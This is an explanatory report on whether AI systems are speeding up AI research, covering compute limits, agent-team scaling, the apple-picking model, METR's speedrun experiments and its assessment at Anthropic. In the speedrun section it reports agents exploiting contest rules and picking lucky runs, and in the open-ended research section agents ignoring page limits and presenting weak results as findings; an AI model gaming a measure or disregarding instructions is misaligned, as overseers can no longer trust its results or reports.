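A company whose AI earns money can relieve several of these shortages by buying more computing power. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026, roughly three times its total for 2025.

Growth at that rate cannot last long. Three more years of tripling would bring OpenAI's yearly bill to $1.35 trillion, while the whole industry's capital spending on AI is now approaching $1 trillion a year. Leading companies could take a larger share of the world's AI chips for a while, since Epoch AI estimates that most of those chips are probably not used for frontier AI. After that, the total supply of chips would have to grow faster, which Epoch AI thinks would require dramatic economic changes. Local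 opposition to data centres is another obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

At recent rates, buying more chips could postpone a shortage for perhaps two or three years. Revenue from much better AI might extend that period, but new factories and power stations take years to build. The extra chips also have to go to the work that is short of them. If a company uses them all for larger models, and useful experiments must get larger as the models do, its researchers can run no more experiments than before.

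## What more AI researchers add

A company with enough chips to run a million copies of an AI researcher and test their ideas would almost certainly not make a million times the progress of one copy. The company could also make each copy work faster, or replace the AI with one that has better ideas. Many models of an intelligence explosion add all three gains into one total of research effort, although the gains behave very differently.

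### Copies, speed and better ideas

More copies are the weakest of the three because they may only duplicate each other's discoveries. The economist Trammell (2026) contrasts research with manufacturing in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A manufacturer that doubles its workers, machines and land can double its output. But if a laboratory doubles its researchers and both teams do the same work, the second team's discovery is a nearly worthless duplicate. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and then combine the results.

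Copies of one model share its blind spots, whereas human researchers differ in training and habits. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance per attempt of solving any problem in one half of a field, and no chance of solving those in the other half. If every copy tries every problem once, one copy solves 5 percent of them on average, ten copies solve 33 percent, and a hundred solve 50 percent, as do a million. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. He expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, because a neural network is far easier to retrain than a person.

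Speeding up an AI researcher leads to less duplicated work than adding copies. One copy that runs ten times as fast can do as much work as ten copies, but it works in sequence and can use each result to choose the next step. Its advantage shrinks when it has to wait for experiments. Extra chips let a company run more experiments at once, but because parts of a training run depend on earlier parts, the company needs better technology, such as faster chips, to shorten each experiment.

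A company can get better ideas by generating more of them and keeping the best, but this is inefficient. Suppose the quality of a model's ideas follows a bell curve like that of IQ scores, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The best of a hundred ideas then scores about 138 on average, and the best of a million about 173. A new model whose ideas are 35 points better on average would reach about 173 with a hundred attempts. Generating more ideas would help more if a few rare ideas were far better than the rest, which may well be true of research. Even then, the company would have to find the best idea among a million, and testing them takes chips.

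### How far teams of agents scale

In October 2026, Naam compared the assumptions of explosion models with experiments on teams of AI agents. In Eth and Davidson's illustrative model, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Alan Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assume in a 2026 paper that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. Naam found that larger teams finish many tasks sooner, but at 100 agents their ability to solve harder problems has risen far less than either assumption implies. He extrapolates that the gap would reach many orders of magnitude at a billion agents. In his reading, the clearest evidence from larger teams shows that gains grow logarithmically, with each tenfold increase in agents adding the same amount, or even more slowly.

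The next table works out both assumptions and compares them with three invented curves that show weak returns. One agent's progress is 1.

| Relationship between agents and progress | 100 agents | A billion agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 times per doubling (Chan and colleagues) | About 570 | About 2.5 trillion |
| Proportional (Eth and Davidson) | 100 | 1 billion |
| Number of agents to the power 0.1 | 1.6 | 7.9 |
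| Logarithmic | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| No further gain after 100 agents | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The last three curves agree at 100 agents and differ fivefold at a billion. The first two of these would be hard to distinguish in experiments with up to 100 agents. Extrapolating to a billion assumes that one curve still holds after the number of agents grows another ten-million-fold, so it can illustrate Naam's argument but adds no evidence for it. Naam acknowledges that the experiments are imperfect, that he would like more data and that the returns may change.

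Naam's comparison at 100 agents is better supported, though it compares two different quantities. The experiments measure how hard a problem a team can solve, while the explosion models depend on how fast a team improves software. A score can rise logarithmically while useful work rises much more steeply, as with chess ratings. A laboratory with a hundred unrelated problems can also give one to each agent, and Naam accepts that output on independent jobs can grow in proportion to the number of agents.

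Some scientific work does divide this cleanly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* describes a study of data from millions of mouse brain cells, in which each agent investigated one genetic change. The agents finished in 32 minutes what the team estimated would have taken people months to a year. In a blind comparison, experts preferred the swarm's reports to a single agent's 75 percent of the time. The findings are leads that scientists still have to test.

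Teams do much worse when their members have to combine what they know:

- Stanford researchers gave single agents and five kinds of team the same amount of compute on problems that took several steps of reasoning. According to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*, the single agent almost always did at least as well, because each handover between agents can lose information. Teams did better when the researchers corrupted much of the input text.
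- Anthropic gave four agents shared evidence that pointed to the wrong answer, and gave the decisive facts to only one or a few of them. Azhar and Warren (2026), in *Why one AI is better than four*, report that most families of models chose correctly in 17 to 36 percent of runs. A single agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time.
- Researchers at NTT Research and Harvard had each agent see part of a national flag and discuss which country it belonged to. Sixteen agents did best, according to Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, and larger groups split into opposing camps.

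These are small tests on artificial tasks, and most of the models in them had probably had little training in teamwork. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, with tools for messaging one another, and Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* suggests that swarms could become a new way to turn computing power into ability. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known in mathematics, in an 88-hour run. But as Naam points out, how much the additional agents contributed cannot be determined from the number of agents alone. That would require a comparison with, say, a hundred agents working for the same length of time.

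Trammell describes the methods for dividing, coordinating and combining research as a separate technology that limits how many researchers can work usefully at once. The standard equation has no such limit, so a company could always double its pace of research by adding enough researchers. If the limit matters, the outcome depends on how fast it rises. The table assumes that AI research would speed itself up if there were no limit.

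| How fast the ceiling rises | What happens once AI does the research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort | The explosion is as fast as in the standard equation |
| More slowly than research effort, but faster than the technology itself | The explosion happens more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain exponential growth | Growth may be faster than before, but it does not keep accelerating |

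AI researchers could begin with a high ceiling, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can read one another's experiment logs without years of training. Trammell still thinks automated research would probably lead to a technological explosion, but he objects to forecasts of its timing that leave out the ceiling. To measure the ceiling, he proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed period.

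### The apple-picking model

Agents often make rapid progress on a problem and then stall, and Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A person can reach every apple but picks slowly. A robot picks quickly and cheaply, but only up to a certain height. The share of apples left on the tree is

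h × exp(−p × P − q × Q) + (1 − h) × exp(−p × P)

Here h is the share of apples within the robots' reach, P and Q are the amounts spent on people and robots, and p and q are the rates at which each group finds apples. The function exp(−x) falls from 1 towards zero as x grows. Spending on robots appears only in the first term, so robots won't pick the high apples however much is spent on them.

In the following example, robots can reach 40 percent of the apples and, for the same money, find those apples five times as fast as people do.

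| Money spent | Share picked by people alone | Share picked by robots alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 percent | 16 percent |
| 2 | 18 percent | 25 percent |
| 5 | 39 percent | 37 percent |
| 10 | 63 percent | 40 percent |
| 20 | 86 percent | 40 percent |

The robots are ahead until spending reaches about 4.4, when people overtake them. A second robot would mostly search branches the first has already cleared. Cunningham and Shetty conclude that one agent can be as good as one person even though two agents are not as good as two people.

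Agents can still improve on the best human work. If people have already spent 10 in the example, they have picked 63 percent of the apples and missed some of the low ones. Robots can then raise the total to 78 percent before they stall. The cheapest plan is to use agents until another dollar spent on them adds no more than a dollar spent on people, and then to switch back to people. Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimate that in March 2026, agents could add the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work to an algorithm that people had already optimised.

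Each new generation of models can make harder improvements, so it brings a burst of gains and then another stall. Overall progress might still look smooth, because companies release models frequently and human discoveries give agents new improvements to find. The standard equation does not capture these bursts because it describes the state of a technology with a single number, A, which does not reflect whether the remaining improvements are easy or hard for an agent.

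The model allows for an explosion if the apples help to build a taller robot. Whether one happens then depends on how densely the apples hang just above the robot's current reach. Suppose that each extra centimetre of reach gives access to two more apples, and that each apple makes the next robot 0.6 centimetres taller. Each centimetre gained then leads to a gain of 1.2 centimetres in the next generation, so the gains grow. With only 1.5 apples per centimetre, each centimetre leads to a gain of 0.9, so the gains shrink. More robots of the same height would not change the result in either case.

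### METR's expenditure horizon

METR (2026) measured the budget at which people overtake agents in a real optimisation problem, which it calls the expenditure horizon. Below this budget, an agent achieves more than people would for the same money. The budget covers computing power for experiments as well as the cost of running the agent.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of prediction error as quickly as possible on eight processors. Contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to less than two minutes by April 2026. METR interviewed two prolific contributors and had an AI model estimate the hours of work behind each record. METR concluded that people needed roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500 of labour, for each 1 percent improvement.

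That cost stayed surprisingly stable while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. This stability implies a difficulty exponent, β, of about zero, though METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The contributors said that good ideas were getting scarcer, but that their skill and tools had improved enough to compensate.

METR then had six AI models try to improve on a record from March 2026 with a training time of about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days. Retesting showed that two older models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.1, had picked out lucky runs rather than made real progress. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a lasting gain of about 1.5 percent, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent.

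These horizons are small compared with the $250,000 of human labour that METR estimates went into the contest. They also depend heavily on the estimate for human labour, which METR calls highly uncertain.

| Assumed human cost of a 1 percent improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the agents' costs in most runs, and METR thinks many of them were wasteful. Cheaper experiments would let the agents reach their plateau sooner, but probably wouldn't raise it. The starting record also included earlier contributions from AI, so some of the easy improvements had already been made.

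The contest's maintainer judged that about 70 percent of the two best models' ideas were good enough to accept, though these accounted for only 50 to 60 percent of the models' speed-up. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly small changes to settings, and the maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some ideas exploited the rules, for example by stopping the training the first time the model reached the target. The maintainer's favorite idea was a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by timing the steps of its own training runs.

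### Open-ended research

In the speedrun, success means lowering a single number. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested something closer to a researcher's whole job. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked agents running on Opus 4.8 to write papers answering them. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits, further credits for processors and full web access. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

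The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credits unspent and hours left, so lack of money was not the reason. They began with ideas much like the original authors', but tested them on small datasets that they had picked by hand or generated, then presented weak negative results as findings. Within ten hours they had abandoned their most ambitious aims, and neither fundamentally changed its approach afterwards. They also ignored explicit instructions, including the page limits.

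Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to get their drafts reviewed by other AI systems. These reviewers never recommended acceptance and identified many of the faults that the human authors later criticised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A thousand attempts might have included a good paper, and AI reviewers that reject bad work could have helped to find it. But more attempts would only help if some took a different approach, and the two agents made similar mistakes even on different questions.

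Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, nearly all the same failures occurred, so the original agent software probably did not cause them. However, the original authors had worked on their questions for months, and a person with only six days might also have fallen short. The test therefore compares the agents with the standard of a top conference, which most researchers could not reach in a week.

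A much larger experiment found a similar weakness. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* reports on 936 agents that chose their own hypotheses within broad themes, exchanged criticism and produced 936 studies in twelve weeks. In a blind comparison, their work scored higher than recent human preprints for rigour and clarity. But only 20 percent of the agents' studies introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89 percent of the human papers. Without human direction, the agents clustered around small models and minor variations on existing benchmarks, and this kind of duplication makes additional copies less valuable.

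The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects such losses throughout AI development. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he identifies three assumptions behind recursive self-improvement: that models can keep improving themselves, that each generation brings larger gains than the last, and that no friction builds up. He accepts that AI will become central to building AI, but expects friction to undermine all three assumptions. In his view, the more agents and computing power a company devotes to a problem, the more repetition and loss it gets.

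Lambert argues that the research that agents can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a model's prediction error or raise a single benchmark score, but a model that improves on these measures isn't always more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together. He estimates that more than 90 percent of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance without making the model worse at other tasks.

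Lambert bases this judgement on experience and does not measure the friction. He forecasts at least a year of rapid progress, followed by a trend that will look more linear than exponential in retrospect, but he doesn't specify the scale. The results of Kirgis and colleagues fit his account of narrow agents but provide little evidence for or against his claim that the friction will last as models improve.

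### What better models add

Most of these experiments measure the effect of adding copies or money without changing the model. Replacing the model can matter much more. In METR's study, $10,000 of GPT-5's work produced no lasting improvement, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept finding improvements after thousands of dollars. Each model had only one long run, so the exact ranking could be luck, but the pattern matches what the apple-picking model predicts when a robot gets taller. Better models may also be better at teamwork. In Anthropic's test with divided evidence, Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, far more often than most of the other models, and Azhar and Warren could not explain why. If newer models generally cooperate better, Trammell's ceiling will rise as models improve, and old experiments with teams will underestimate what later teams can do.

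AI systems have also found improvements that skilled people had missed. Cunningham and Shetty collected several examples:

- Google reported in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had made an important program for training its Gemini models 23 percent faster. A better method of scheduling also recovered 0.7 percent of Google's computing power worldwide.
- The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent adjust a small language model's training for about two days. It tried about 700 changes, and the 20 or so that worked made training about 11 percent faster. Karpathy had not found them himself.
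- A system called TTT-Discover made a program used in protein prediction more than 15 percent faster than the best human versions. Expert engineers said that its strategy resembled that of the best people but was better executed.

In all three cases, the system could test its ideas quickly against a clear measure. Cunningham and Shetty note that observers often describe such discoveries as shallow. They contrast two AI contributions to the speedrun, which cut training time by about 1.2 and 0.9 percent, with Muon, a training method that people developed for the contest in 2024. Muon cut training time by 21 percent, and developers have since used it in far larger models. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI, because there was more left to improve in 2024. Since the start of 2025, no contribution by people or AI has cut training time by more than 8 percent.

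Many shallow improvements might be enough for a long time. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI now excels at, where great persistence yields many easy discoveries. AI went from unreliable addition to solving famous problems in about three years, so it can evidently improve very fast in a field. But mathematicians can often check a proof without an experiment, so Patel's comparison is most convincing for the parts of AI research that are easy to test. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, which should show whether better models also choose better research directions.

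## What measurements inside AI companies show

Tests on a few agents can't show how strong the feedback loop is across a whole company, where people, AI systems and experiments all contribute to the same model. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the three factors whose product must exceed 1 for AI research to speed itself up, and concluded that the loop was still too weak for that.

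### A threshold of 15 percent

Cunningham and colleagues set the returns to research, r, at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each roughly tripled every year. They used 6.5, the number of points that an e-fold increase in compute adds on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for the response of capability to algorithms. The product of the three factors then exceeds 1 only if the third, the response of research effort to capability, exceeds 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra ECI point must therefore raise a company's research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 percent more productive.

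No one has published a measurement of that kind, so Cunningham and colleagues looked at a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. In Anthropic's April 2026 technical report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, staff estimated their gain from using Claude at about fourfold. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. At 15 percent per point, the gain would be more than ninefold.

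With these numbers the loop has a strength of about 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires. But several of the inputs are guesses, including r. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly efficiency growth from 1.5-fold for small-scale pretraining to tenfold for everything that goes into a model. They also had to guess the growth of research effort, because AI companies don't publish how they divide their spending among staff, experiments and AI workers. The table shows how the threshold changes. Its last row is a hypothetical case in which AI workers have made research effort grow faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed.

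| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | r | Rise in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15 percent |
| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 1.1 | 13 percent |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7 percent |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 0.7 | 23 percent |

If the tenfold estimate is right and nothing else changes, a return of 9 percent per point is already above the threshold.

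The estimated return of 9 percent per point is no more reliable. It combines a productivity gain that staff reported around the release of Mythos Preview with the ECI score of a different model, Opus 4.8. It also treats research effort as growing by as much as staff productivity, although Cunningham and colleagues warn that research needs more than labour. If staff and experiments matter equally and each can partly replace the other (a σ of 1), making staff four times as productive only doubles research effort. The return then drops to about 4 percent per point and the strength of the loop to 0.28.

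However, an average since early 2025 could hide a recent rise in the return. A return of 4 percent for each of the first eight points and 14 percent for each of the last eight would also multiply to about four. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is probably increasing, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. They also cite an Anthropic test of choosing the next step in a research project, in which Mythos Preview's choices beat those of human researchers 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025.

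Another way to estimate the return is to look at the share of research spending that goes on running AI workers, though the data are poor. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how many extra copies of the old model one ECI point is worth. Their estimate is outdated, but it implies that the share would have to be at least half for one point to be worth 15 percent. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months, which means the share began at 1 percent or less.

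### What staff and companies report

The fourfold gain is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, explains in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that if the figure were literally true, Anthropic would value its AI tools as much as having every technical employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without them. Redwood considers this very unlikely, and would expect powerful AI much sooner if it were true.

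People find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. In a survey of technical workers published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. Speed can increase more than value if people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In the same month, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and criticised its staff survey for the small sample and for the coarseness and framing of the questions.

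Counts of code avoid self-assessment, but they don't measure how useful the code is. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. If coding made up a third of the value of research work and σ were 1, eight times the code would double research output. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried several standard economic models, and all of them implied a gain of more than twofold from coding agents alone. These estimates hold only if each line of code is as useful and concise as before, which is doubtful when AI can write long programs at almost no cost. Kwa presents his analysis as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree.

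Anthropic also reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, though Claude models made the ratings. Naam points out that the same data contain no case in which AI completed the work autonomously. The increase would still matter for the feedback loop, because AI can add to research effort while people supervise it.

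### Naam's estimate of the gap

Naam calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is to sustain itself. This puts its current strength at 0.1 to 0.2, compared with the 0.56 that follows from Cunningham and colleagues' figures. Both estimates are below the threshold of 1, and the gap between them is within the uncertainty of the inputs. For example, suppose that AI had doubled staff productivity, in line with the top of METR's survey range, instead of quadrupling it, and that staff account for half of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues' formula then gives a strength of 0.14, so the loop would have to be about seven times as strong. Naam may have reached his figure in a different way, but a gap of this size does not require extreme assumptions.

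Naam assumes that recent returns are a guide to future returns. He accepts that a major conceptual breakthrough could change them, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that the data need to improve.

OpenAI's figures on its own research tasks are an important part of his evidence. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without human help only 86 percent of the time. At that rate, an agent that had to complete ten such tasks in a row, with no chance to correct a mistake, would succeed about 22 percent of the time. The length of task that the models completed with 80 percent reliability was no greater in July than over the first seven months of 2026 as a whole. The scenario *AI 2027* had predicted about 11 hours by July, 44 times the 15 minutes that OpenAI found.

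These figures are good evidence against the idea that AI could soon run OpenAI's research without people, but weaker evidence about the strength of the self-improvement loop. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and as models improve they may hand over harder tasks of the same length, which would hide the improvement. A model that needs one correction in an afternoon can also save a researcher most of that afternoon, even though the task does not count as an autonomous success.

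### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

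Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called the estimate very uncertain and said the true pace could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

METR measured the pace using Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores since October 2025 grew at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. They affect the result, since Anthropic's technical report on Haiku 5.5, which left out the newest ones, gave a figure of 1.7.

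According to Bot Mutiny, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across reasonable methods, and including models from all developers reduced the acceleration to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's scores may understate how fast it was progressing before October 2025, in which case its real acceleration is smaller than 1.9. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, which would make the comparison misleading.

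The index measures tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate how much models have improved in general. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up and thought that other factors had probably contributed more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the speed-up, then without AI, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. People still ran the research and mostly used AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that AI would soon contribute more through fully autonomous work.

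The public cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team. The benchmark estimate is the best-documented part of the assessment, but the 80 percent figure is a judgement that readers must largely take on trust.

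METR also saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. This finding bears directly on the limits that Whitfill, Wu and others proposed, but METR had little confidence in it, having changed its mind several times during the assessment. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. The finding also doesn't rule out a bottleneck. A shortage of experiments, for example, might appear only once AI supplied far more research labour than it does now.

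Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In August it said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version had a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

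Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the acceleration would help competitors speed up too. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks". That analysis could settle some questions about the data, but it would not be independent.

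### What a doubled rate can mean

A doubled rate of progress does not necessarily mean that a company has a self-sustaining feedback loop, even if AI caused the whole increase. The company's outside inputs, such as people and chips, may have grown too, as Anthropic's did. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but training compute can still contribute to progress while growing at its old rate.

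A simple example shows how little can be learned from the first year. Suppose λ and β are both 1, and research effort and algorithmic efficiency had both tripled every year because a company kept adding people and chips. AI then starts to help with the research, while the company keeps adding people and chips as before. The table gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency as a multiple of its old rate, so 2 means efficiency grows ninefold in a year instead of threefold. "Feedback" is the strength of the loop, which must exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself.

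| What AI adds | First year | Second year | If people and chips then stop growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-off 3.5-fold rise in research effort | 1.9 | 1.2 | Progress slows |
| A one-off doubling of effort, plus feedback of 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Progress slows |
| Feedback of 1.05 | 1.9 | 7.4 | Progress accelerates |

In the first row, a useful tool arrives once, and its effect fades as difficulty rises. In the second, each gain from people and chips leads to a further gain half as large, then one a quarter as large, and so on. The total is twice the original gain, so growth stays at double its old rate as long as the numbers of people and chips keep growing. Only the third row describes self-sustaining acceleration, and in the first year it looks almost the same as the others.

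By the same reasoning, the feedback of 0.56 that Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply would eventually make algorithms improve 2.3 times as fast as they would without feedback. So METR's result is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the loop has not reached the threshold, but also with the loop having just crossed it.

A second year of data would help separate these cases, if METR or someone else could measure the new models in the same way. A fading speed-up would suggest the first row, and a steady speed-up would suggest the second. A rising speed-up would be harder to interpret, because the company might have bought more chips, or AI might have started doing more kinds of work. Analysts would then have to estimate how much of the rise came from outside inputs and subtract it. METR had access to data on headcount and compute, but it would also need to know how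 much each contributes to research.

A company could get evidence sooner by comparing consecutive models. It could randomly assign similar research projects to teams using the old or new model, give both the same experiment budget, and measure the difference in progress per ECI point. Cunningham and colleagues recommend randomised trials of this sort. A result well below 15 percent would suggest that the loop is still too weak, although that threshold depends on the company's value of r.

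Informal polls at Anthropic hint at what such a trial could measure. Staff who used the best internal model in October said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the new model were at most about five ECI points better, that doubling would mean each point raised individual productivity by 15 percent or more. But METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

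### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, draws a much more alarming conclusion from it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of two. Her estimate has three steps:

1. Capability grows through both better algorithms and more training compute. If only algorithms have sped up, they must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty about METR's figures, she uses 2 to 3.
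2. Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and σ is 1, research labour must have become 4 to 9 times as productive, the square of the previous figure.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, the gain in labour may have to be about tenfold just to maintain it.

Cotra compares the result to a bubble in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. She notes that the result agrees well with the twelvefold gain in the staff polls. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

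The second step depends heavily on its assumptions. If labour counted for two-thirds of research effort, labour would have to increase about 4 to 5 times to speed up algorithms 2.5 to 3 times, before allowing for difficulty. If σ were 0.5 instead, with equal weights and the same experiments, more labour could no more than double research effort, so labour alone could not produce that acceleration. So if METR's estimate is right and Anthropic did not greatly expand its experiments, either labour can replace experiments more easily than the pessimists about bottlenecks believe, or AI has helped people to learn more from each experiment. This may be the assessment's most important implication for the debate about computing power, but it is indirect, since the public does not know how much computing power Anthropic added for experiments.

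The agreement between tenfold and twelvefold is weak support, because one number comes from a rough model and the other from the polls that METR discounted. The extrapolation to superintelligence also requires acceleration to compound. If the pace of algorithmic progress has settled, a tripling requires a feedback strength of only 0.67, and at that strength the acceleration would not compound without further growth in outside inputs. As Cotra's own third step shows, each rise in the pace also raises the amount of labour needed to sustain it. The 15 percent threshold is meant to test whether AI labour grows fast enough to meet that need.

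Her argument doesn't depend entirely on the extreme forecast. Anthropic's policy on dangerous capabilities includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company reaches when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Doubling the rate of an unusually slow period would not be enough. Anthropic told prospective investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold for an early warning.

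### Why public data look calmer

Released models alone may not show the acceleration. Epoch AI estimated from data up to September 1, 2026 that the best ECI score had grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024, close to the 15 points a year it had found in data ending in December 2025. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no lasting change in the rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading. However, three models from a few months are a small sample, and another jump followed by slower progress could produce similar scores.

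The two records also measure different things. Epoch AI tracks the best public model from any company, which leaves out unreleased models. One company's progress can also speed up while the overall leader's does not. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers lies between Anthropic's acceleration and the steady public trend. Several people who study the subject had expected a smaller speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

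Records of discoveries could provide a check independent of benchmark scores. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public time series of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had raised the rate. A rise can mean that AI has reached a new supply of easy discoveries, as in the apple-picking model, so the rise would have to last through several generations of models to be evidence of more than a spurt. Public series also leave out the improvements that AI companies keep secret, which are the ones that feed their next models.
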